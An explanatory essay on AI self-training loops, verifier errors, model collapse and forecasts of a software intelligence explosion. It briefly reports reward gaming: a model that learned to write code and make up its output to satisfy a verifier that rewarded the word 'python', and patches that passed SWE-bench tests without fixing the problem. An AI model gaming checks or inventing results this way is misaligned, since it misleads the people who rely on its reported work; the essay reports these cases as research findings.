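In the first case below, the verifier always accepts the same kind of wrong answer, such as one with a particular mistake. In the second, it accepts wrong answers at random.

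| Round | Repeated errors: true accuracy | Repeated errors: share accepted | Random errors: true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 60.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 66.7% | 80.0% | 66.7% |
| 2 | 75.0% | 90.0% | 78.8% |
| 3 | 79.2% | 95.0% | 86.8% |
| 5 | 82.3% | 98.8% | 95.1% |
| Limit | 83.3% | 100% | 100% |

In the first case, the model begins with five right answers for every wrong one that the verifier misses. The verifier accepts both, so the ratio never changes. Accuracy settles at five sixths, although the model appears to become perfect when the verifier scores it. In the second case, each wrong answer has to pass the verifier again in every round, so wrong answers gradually disappear.

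Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju derive a similar limit in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) for a loop in which a stronger model corrects every rejected answer. If the first model's error rate is q₀ and the verifier misses a fraction β₀ of the errors, the final error rate is about q₀β₀ at most, or 10% in the example above. The table's error rate is higher (16.7%) because that model trains on its own accepted answers, including the wrong ones.

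Rajput and colleagues could not test the limit on real language models, because their loop made the models worse. But they found that a verifier's estimate of the error rate can be far too low. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the estimate stayed near 3% while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. The verifier also missed more errors from stronger models, accepting 12% of a 0.5-billion-parameter model's wrong answers and 55% of a 14-billion-parameter model's. A fixed verifier may therefore become less reliable as a loop improves the model.

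Training experiments support the distinction between random and repeated errors. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) compares the share of right answers that a verifier accepts with the share of wrong answers it accepts. Random errors mostly slow training as long as the share of right answers accepted is larger, but if it is smaller, more training makes the model worse. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, added errors to a perfect verifier for arithmetic. Random errors only delayed learning, but when the verifier accepted any answer close to the right one, the model levelled off early because nearly every attempt was earning a reward by about step 50.

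The most damaging verifier error was accepting any response that contained the word "python". The model learned to write code and make up the code's output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. The verifier accepted few wrong answers at the start of that run, so a low initial error rate did not guarantee safety. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies and similarly concluded that the structure of a verifier's errors matters more than their frequency. They also report exceptions to the claim that random errors are harmless, including a Llama model that collapsed when 30% of its rewards were wrong.

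Real verifiers make both kinds of mistake. According to Gupta and Joshi, programs that compare final answers mostly err by rejecting correct answers in an unexpected format, while program tests and language-model judges more often accept wrong ones. One group of researchers sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of the benchmark that the Darwin Gödel Machine used, and for 28.5% of them found patches that passed the tests without fixing the problem.

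Zhou and colleagues isolated the verifier's effect most cleanly, by changing only the filter. A looser check accepted 887 of 888 candidate games, of which only 73 launched without errors. Training on games that passed this check gave no improvement. The team then trained a smaller model on 1,300 solutions to programming problems and varied the share that were correct.

| Correct solutions in the training set | Gain on new problems |
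|---|---|
| 100% | 7.4 points |
| 75% | 5.4 points |
| 50% | 3.6 points |
| 25% | 1.9 points |

Wrongly rejecting three quarters of the correct solutions made no measurable difference, as long as enough remained to fill the training set. Sampling four times as many attempts added 1.6 points with a strict filter, but had no detectable benefit with a looser filter that accepted partly correct programs.

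Hard problems make false acceptances especially costly. If a model's success rate is α and the verifier accepts a fraction ε of wrong answers, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

(1 − α)ε / (α + (1 − α)ε).

If a checker accepts every correct solution and 5% of wrong ones, about 5% of the accepted solutions are wrong when the model succeeds half the time, and 71% are wrong when it succeeds 2% of the time. As *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) points out, heavy sampling makes problems the model rarely solves more likely to enter the training data, so trying to extend a model's range can also fill the data with errors.

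### When the answer key is wrong

A verifier that compares answers with a key inherits any mistakes in the key. For *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues asked physicists for 50 unpublished research problems with known answers and gave them to several AI systems. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 49. At first it appeared to have missed several more, but when the researchers consulted the physicists, they found subtle errors in the human solutions. The corrected solutions all agreed with the model's.

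*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun et al., 2026) found the same problem on a larger scale. Physicists reviewed apparent model errors on six benchmarks and blamed most of them on faulty questions, wrong reference solutions or grading mistakes. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions written by experts, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47.3% before the review and 78.7% on the questions that remained after it. For four of the benchmarks, including this one, the reviewers examined only questions that the model had failed on every attempt, so they would have missed any wrong reference solution that the model matched.

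Errors in an answer key matter more as a model improves. Suppose that 4% of the answers in the key are wrong and that the model's mistakes never match them. When the model is right 60% of the time, about 6% of the answers marked wrong are actually right. When it is right 98% of the time, the figure is about 66%.

Both studies tested finished models, so neither shows what training on a faulty key would do. But GRPO, the method used to train DeepSeek-R1, could reinforce the key's mistakes. If 15 of 16 attempts are right and the last repeats the key's mistake, GRPO gives the wrong attempt an advantage of 3.87 and pushes the model away from the other 15. If all 16 are right, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A human answer key can stop being useful before the model reaches a perfect score on it. A strong model's disagreements with the key can show where to look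 for mistakes, but in both studies experts still had to work out whether the model or the key was right.

### Loss of variety and model collapse

Model collapse is the decline that can occur when each generation of models trains on the previous generation's output. That output is only a sample, so rare things are easily lost. If something has a 1% chance of appearing in each document, there is a 37% chance that 100 documents will not contain it, and a model trained only on those documents cannot recover it. The next model then samples from a narrower range, and errors also build up. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable when models train only on synthetic data. Selection can change this because the verifier's decisions add information from outside the model. In the arithmetic experiments in *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), a model trained on 10 million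 unchecked synthetic examples did worse than the model that had produced them, while a perfect verifier nearly doubled accuracy. Retaining human data also helps, because it keeps rare material in every generation's training set.

Neither filtering nor human data is certain to work in the long run. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) proved that a simple statistical model repeatedly trained on filtered data converges to the verifier's own estimate. Filtering reduces random error at first, but if the verifier is biased, the gains later level off or reverse. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) cites work showing that regularly adding new real data prevents collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work arguing that keeping all the old data only delays collapse.

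The loops in the table differ from the worst case because nearly all of them select their data, and some, such as AlphaProof, also retain human examples. But selection can itself reduce variety. In Song and colleagues' repeated loop, pass@k fell at large k when the model judged its own answers, but not when they used correct labels instead. It also fell when a much larger model judged the answers, because that model still accepted some wrong ones and the smaller model concentrated on them.

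That experiment isolates false acceptances as one cause of lost variety. There must be others, because Yue and colleagues' models lost variety despite training with answer keys. ReST-EM also used answer keys and did not show this loss, but its training method and model were different.

### Size, computation and the highest possible score

These limits are easiest to separate in small board games. Jones, and later Neumann and Gros, varied network size and computation while keeping the rules and learning method fixed, and could compare their agents with perfect play. For AlphaZero in chess, the effects of draws, network size and total computation have not been separated.

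The effect of size is harder to isolate in language models because larger models usually start out better. Absolute Zero gained more with larger coding models, which might reflect either their capacity or what they already knew. Zhou and colleagues also ran their video-game loop with an 8-billion-parameter model and the same verifier. The smaller model's successful games covered 31, 51 and 75 of the training briefs over the three rounds. Its coverage was still growing, but it was lower than the larger model's in every round, which left it less to learn from.

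A loop can also appear to stop improving because the model has reached the maximum score on a test. After two rounds, Zhou and colleagues' larger model could produce at least one working game for each of the 25 test briefs in 32 attempts, the maximum on that measure. In the third round, the share of individual attempts that worked still rose from 30.9% to 42.2%.

### Causes that remain mixed

R-Zero combines more of these limits than any other case, because its labels became increasingly wrong, its solutions became less varied and it had no outside information. During R-Zero's 15-round run, Wang and colleagues also tracked the spread of rewards, the randomness of the model's choices and two measures of text variety. All four fluctuated and none followed the decline in accuracy, so no single measure was enough to identify the cause.

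A more direct test would keep R-Zero's questions and training procedure but replace the majority vote with labels from a much stronger model. If accuracy still fell after the fourth round, wrong labels could not be the main cause.

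## Do these precedents predict self-improving AI research?

Arguments about what AlphaGo Zero implied for AI in general began in October 2017, the month its results came out. Three responses from that month introduced most of the ideas in today's debate.

### The 2017 exchange

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the economist Robin Hanson had long disagreed about whether one AI system could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, an event they called "foom". Hanson expected gradual progress because he thought capability comes mostly from accumulated knowledge of each field and from specialised components that many companies build and sell to one another. Yudkowsky thought a better basic design could matter more than both.

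In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky counted the program as evidence for his side. AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better without it. It was simpler than earlier versions, and a single laboratory had built it. In two years, computer Go had also gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any of them. Yudkowsky conceded that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo was not a general AI. But he argued that people had produced this jump merely by improving and simplifying a design, before any AI was improving itself.

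Hanson replied that fast progress in one narrow domain is weak evidence about a system able to compete with the whole world economy. Programmers already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists, and AlphaGo Zero added one more. Most real problems still require complicated combinations of such tools. He thought the complexity of broadly capable systems, such as the human brain, would be better evidence.

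Later results partly support both Yudkowsky and Hanson. When DeepMind trained different networks on the same stored games, design changes alone added about 1,200 Elo points, as Yudkowsky would expect. But KataGo's fifty-fold gain in efficiency came from many separate improvements, some specific to Go, which is closer to Hanson's view. Language models fit both views, because one general method covers mathematics, programming and writing but depends on accumulated human knowledge, which AlphaGo Zero did not use.

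Neither argument explained how a loop like AlphaGo Zero's could work outside games. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), Paul Christiano proposed a general version of amplification and distillation. For example, a model could break a hard question into parts, have copies of itself answer each part, then train to give the combined answer directly.

Christiano was proposing a route to safe AI, not forecasting fast progress. He hoped that letting a well-intentioned system think for longer would make it smarter without changing its intentions. A commenter on the post noticed a difference that also matters for forecasts. The result of a Go game keeps the program's estimates tied to reality, but a model that consults copies of itself has no such signal.

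### Four premises

The modern argument extends Christiano's scheme from choosing moves to doing research. Jack Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, wrote that he now expects AI to take over AI research from end to end. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic. For self-generated data to drive the process, four things have to be true:

1. AI can amplify its research, so that more computation produces better work and not just more of it.
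2. Something can recognise the better work.
3. Training on that work produces a better researcher.
4. The cycle can repeat without the gains dying away.

| Premise | Cases that support it | Cases that weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Search in Hex, Go and Lean; AlphaEvolve's chains of edits | DeepSeek's failed attempt at tree search over text |
| Recognition | Game rules, proof checkers, program tests, measured running times | R-Zero's majority vote, ReST's reward model |
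| Training | AlphaGo Zero, AlphaProof and DeepSeek-R1, each in its own subject | None directly, but AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine trained no model |
| Repetition | AlphaGo Zero's 40 days, AlphaProof's main run | R-Zero, ReST-EM, models that judge their own answers |

Almost all the supporting cases involve tasks that a program can score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested AI on research without a fixed score. Two agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 each received the central question of a different unpublished paper submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the language model and further credits for computing. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as they would any conference submission.

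The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. More time and money did little to improve the research. Both agents used less than half of their language-model budget, gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and never fundamentally changed direction after that. A Go program with time left would have kept searching and probably found a better move.

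The agents were better at recognising bad research than at doing good research. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the faults that the human authors later found and never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their findings instead of redesigning the experiments. A self-generated data loop needs a model to be better at verifying than at generating, as it was here, but it also needs some drafts to pass. None did, so a method like STaR would have had no successful papers to train on.

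Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading AI-written work. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, they found nearly all the same failures. Stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra, have come out since, so the results may be out of date.

Agents do much better on research whose results can be measured with a number. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which agents beat human experts at speeding up the training of small language models, using a weaker model to train a stronger one, and improving the software that runs automated experiments. The first two premises are therefore well supported for the measurable parts of AI research, including much of the work on making training cheaper.

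The third premise has the least evidence. In the Amazon team's study, knowledge from past experiments helped language models predict the results of new ones, but the team did not train a model on that knowledge. OpenAI said in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. This is an example of AI doing research, but it isn't evidence that an AI can become a better researcher by learning from its own results.

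Practice on measurable problems might also fail to improve other parts of research. In a 2026 Forethought article, Tom Davidson writes that what models learn from reinforcement learning still seems to carry over to other tasks only to a limited degree. If that continues, developers may have to create training data for most parts of a researcher's job, perhaps by recording researchers' screens. Davidson accepts that this could significantly delay the automation of AI research. His more optimistic argument is about what happens after that automation.

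### Davidson's case on data

Davidson starts with a company whose AIs, working alone, would make about as much progress as its human researchers working alone. He thinks this company would not need ever larger amounts of data, because better AI software means getting the same ability from less computation and data, and researchers can reuse data in many experiments. He sees more serious problems in data quality and in the lack of data on new methods.

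Part of his answer is that learning algorithms transfer even when trained networks do not. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the AlphaZero algorithm can train a separate network for each game. The transformer, the standard design for language models, also works for images, sound and robot control. AI researchers could therefore develop a learning method on some computer tasks, test it on very different ones, and keep whatever carries over. The ideal result would be a method that learns from as few examples as a person does. Language models now train on roughly 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person takes in over a lifetime, according to a footnote in the Forethought newsletter version of the article.

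AlphaProof supports this argument because it applied an AlphaZero-style loop to theorem proving, though only after DeepMind had found a new source of problems. DeepSeek's failure with tree search counts against the argument. The loop carried over to new domains when people could supply a verifier and suitable problems, and Davidson's forecast requires AI to supply both.

The second part of the argument concerns the ceiling that human quality sets on training data. So far, developers have improved their data mainly by filtering out poor text and paying experts for good examples. Davidson thinks an AI could exceed this ceiling by using a lot of computation, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it. An expert can already build a training task that no human could complete. AlphaGo Zero trained on better data than people could supply, though the rules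 of Go determined the winner of every game.

Davidson also notes that existing forecasts, including his own, extrapolate past gains in training efficiency, and he finds it plausible that a large fraction of those gains came from better data. If so, the forecasts are too fast for a period when better data are harder to make. Tom Reed (2026) argues in *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* that better data account for most of the gains and that the record of purely algorithmic improvements looks weak. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes experiments to isolate the role of data. One reason Davidson gives to think the effect is small is that data in many areas are already close to the human ceiling, yet progress there may not have slowed.

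Davidson uses the term "paradigm tax" for the disadvantage of working with a new method that humans have not written about. When AI first matches human researchers overall, it will probably still need far more examples than they do to learn something new. If it then invents a replacement for the transformer, it could be worse than human researchers at working with the new method. One AI-written paper would not be enough to teach the method to the next model. The AI company could generate a large and varied set of examples, improve its learning algorithms, or avoid some promising methods because teaching them would take too many resources, but each of these options would slow progress.

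SEAL's lists of implications and the experiment with rewritten web documents suggest that AI-written teaching material can help models learn, but people wrote the source text in both cases. Teaching material for a new research method would also need to show how to use the method and when it fails, which someone would first have to find out through experiments.

Davidson would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the length of a software intelligence explosion. This estimate is a judgement rather than the output of a model, and it excludes the delay before AI can automate research.

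### Retraining each successor from scratch

Davidson's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) examines a separate source of delay. A leading model takes about three months to train. If AI research sped up a great deal, each new discovery might require a long training run before it could produce a better AI researcher.

The first of the article's two models is a simple calculation. Davidson estimates that, without retraining, AI software has to double in efficiency about five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, the company must also halve the length of its training runs, or they will hold up the faster research. It can do this by using one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model in half the time. The pace therefore doubles after six software doublings instead of five, so acceleration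 takes about 20% longer.

Suppose that finding improvements takes ten months and training the next model takes three, for a total of 13. After five software doublings, finding improvements takes five months. If training still takes three, the total is eight months, so the pace has not quite doubled. A sixth doubling cuts training to a month and a half and the total to six and a half months, half the original. This assumes that the company can spread training over enough chips to shorten it, and that research stops while a model trains. In practice, research and training would overlap.

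The second model is a spreadsheet. It starts with a newly trained AI that can do all AI research, and with software improving about ten times as fast as today. In the version with retraining, half the computation goes to finding better algorithms and half to training. The spreadsheet calculates the time until software becomes infinitely good. That can't happen in reality, but the calculated time is useful for comparing scenarios.

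| Software doublings before the pace doubles, without retraining | No retraining | First run of 30 days | First run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

The often-cited increase from 5 months to 16 comes from the middle row, which assumes faster acceleration than Davidson's main estimate of five doublings. The delay is so much larger than 20% because the spreadsheet assumes that training runs are still long when AI suddenly takes over research, while the simpler calculation assumes that companies have been shortening them all along. How much retraining matters therefore depends on how suddenly research is automated. Some improvements, such as running an existing model more efficiently, need no retraining.

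Neither model includes data. Both effectively assume that each successor will have suitable training data when needed and that producing the data uses no extra computation. The loops in earlier sections suggest that these assumptions are optimistic. For example, most of AlphaGo Zero's computation seems to have gone into generating games.

The spreadsheet can give a rough estimate of the delay. If a fifth of the computation went to generating data, in line with the guesses in Transformer, research and training would each get 20% less. Everything would then take 25% longer, so the 16 months would become 20. If half the computation went to generating data, the 16 months would become 32.

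Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) presents a fuller model, which counts data as part of software but leaves out how AI would produce the data. It gives a roughly 60% chance that AI research would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Adding retraining hardly changes these figures. According to the article, its assumptions may be too optimistic if companies must use significant computation to generate high-quality data.

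### Whether the handicap stays the same

Davidson's conclusion that progress would still accelerate depends on data problems slowing every stage by about the same proportion. In his example, AI would take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If the lack of human data makes each stage 50% longer, the first takes 6 months and the second takes 1.5 months, so the second is still four times as fast as the first.

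A handicap that grows from one stage to the next could cancel the acceleration. Let Tₙ be the time that stage n would take without data problems, and hₙ the factor by which those problems lengthen it. Progress accelerates between two stages only if

hₙ₊₁Tₙ₊₁ < hₙTₙ.

In the example, the handicap would have to grow almost fourfold between the stages for the second to take as long as the first. The margin is that wide only because the acceleration is so fast. If the pace instead doubled after every five software doublings, each doubling would take about 13% less time than the one before, and a handicap that grew by 15% per doubling would cancel the speedup.

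The margin is narrower still in Forethought's fuller model, where each software doubling takes

2^(p(1/r − 1))

times as long as the previous one. Here r is the number of times software doubles when total research effort doubles, and p measures how much faster research goes with more researchers working in parallel. At the article's median values, r = 1.2 and p = 0.3, each doubling takes 0.966 times as long as the one before, so a handicap growing by about 3.5% per doubling would stop the acceleration. The model already assumes that returns to research fall as software nears its limits, so acceleration at these values would not last long anyway.

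In several of the language-model loops, the feedback became less useful as training continued. R-Zero's labels became less accurate as its questions became harder, and models that filtered their own answers soon gained almost nothing from doing so. The verifier that Rajput and colleagues tested also missed more of the errors made by stronger models.

In Go, by contrast, scoring a finished game takes the same amount of work whether the players are beginners or superhuman, and in the MuZero experiment longer searches stayed useful throughout training. But a verifier that stays reliable does not guarantee steady improvement. Bailey and colleagues' theorem prover's improvement slowed towards a limit even though Lean checked every proof equally well, probably because the prover was running out of useful problems it could solve.

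These plateaus don't refute Davidson's conclusion, because most of the experiments kept the verifier, the learning method and the original model fixed. In a software intelligence explosion, AI researchers would be working to improve all three. KataGo became far more efficient because people kept improving the method around its self-play loop. But the plateaus weaken the assumption that the handicap would stay constant. Losing human data may be a one-time setback, while checking research and finding suitable problems could keep getting harder. Davidson's conclusion holds only if AI researchers can improve their verifiers and problems fast enough to offset that growing difficulty.

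Davidson considers one way the handicap could change that would favour faster progress. If data become gradually harder to improve as they approach the human ceiling, past progress already includes part of the slowdown. Above the ceiling, AI would no longer face that growing difficulty, and progress could accelerate more than forecasts suggest. He thinks a single step up in difficulty is more likely, because extracting data from people and constructing them from nothing are quite different tasks.

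A reader of the newsletter version suggested that research taste, the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing, goes out of date as a field advances. If AI needs far more examples than a person to renew its taste, progress might not accelerate until AI can learn about as efficiently as people do. Davidson gives a partial answer in a footnote. People could keep doing the parts of research where data is scarce, and without their help AI could compensate by testing constantly and thinking much more. He expects this to slow AI research considerably, but not enough to prevent AI from matching human researchers overall.

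The same issue arises for limits other than data. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* considers how well research can be split among many workers. If parallelization improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

### Tacit skills and scarce experts

Reed's main objection is that much of the data does not exist. If nobody has recorded how to do something, an algorithm that needs a thousandth as much data still has nothing to learn from. Most writing about a skill is description and advice, and he argues that training on it is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. Programming is an exception because the code people leave behind is the work itself.

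AI research falls somewhere between the two. Its code is often public, and its papers report results but rarely record the ideas that researchers dropped after an hour, or how they decided that a disappointing result was a bug. The agents in the NeurIPS experiment were good at the engineering but bad at that kind of judgement, as we would expect if Reed is right. Still, two papers aren't enough to establish that missing data was the cause.

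Reed's essay is mostly about whether AI could master other work after automating its own research, but he told Transformer that the argument also applies to AI research. He lists experiment design, research taste, coordinating many lines of work and running huge computing clusters among the skills that people learn through experience. Companies could record their experts, but he expects this to take months and the first attempts to fail. He expects small delays like these to lengthen the takeoff by several years.

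Davidson's reply is stronger for AI research than for most other work. An AI company can watch its own researchers, see where its models fail, and ask its in-house experts to help fix the problem. Its automated researchers would also produce records of their experiments, including the failed ones. The Amazon team's results suggest that such records are useful but do not show that a model can learn taste from them.

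Peter McIntyre of Trajectory Labs sees human expertise as the main bottleneck in building training environments. He doubts that experts' recordings would be much use with current methods, because the recordings are too unstructured. He also told Transformer that scaling up too quickly will "just produce slop". Reed describes similarly slow work at Mechanize, which also builds training environments. One engineer there typically spends a week on an environment that addresses a single weakness in a model.

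AI could take over some of this work. DeepSeek used an earlier model to generate test cases for thousands of programming problems, and GPT-5 has written practice tasks in machine learning. Both efforts relied on existing material, such as past contest submissions and public datasets. McIntyre's argument would be much weaker if AI could build environments for skills that nobody had yet turned into a scored task.

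Even a carefully built test can overstate a model's ability. Reed notes that project maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. He expects an isolated AI company to face the same problem, with each new model improving more on internal tests than at the work itself. The company would have some protection in AI research, because it could check whether a new method trains a better model, but it would still need a reliable way to decide what counts as better.

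### Slow trials and unscored work

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who expect AI to spread gradually like earlier technologies, compare AlphaZero with self-driving cars, according to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*. Both learn by trial and error. AlphaZero could play millions of games in hours, but companies have to test cars cautiously on real roads. Waymo's cars took about 20 years to develop.

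AI research is closer to Go than driving is, since its experiments run on computers and failed ones don't injure anyone. But a useful experiment can take days or weeks, and a shorter version may give misleading results. The comparison therefore suggests that progress would be slower than AlphaZero's, but not that AI research will take decades to automate.

*What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), Narayanan's keynote at a machine-learning conference that year, puts more weight on what a program can check. He takes recursive self-improvement seriously and thinks AI could soon greatly improve its own speed and efficiency, which are easy to measure. He does not expect the same for creativity, because nobody has a clear test for it.

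Narayanan also points out that companies could mean very different things by self-improvement. At one extreme, a language model proposes changes to its successor's design or data, and a program keeps those that raise a score. He compares this to the automated tuning that AI developers have used for years. At the other extreme, AI replaces the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people whose ideas go into AI systems. AlphaEvolve's faster training code for Gemini is closer to the first extreme. His comparison may understate what automated search can do, since AlphaEvolve also found a better way to multiply matrices than any mathematician had in 56 years, although people had told it exactly what to look for.
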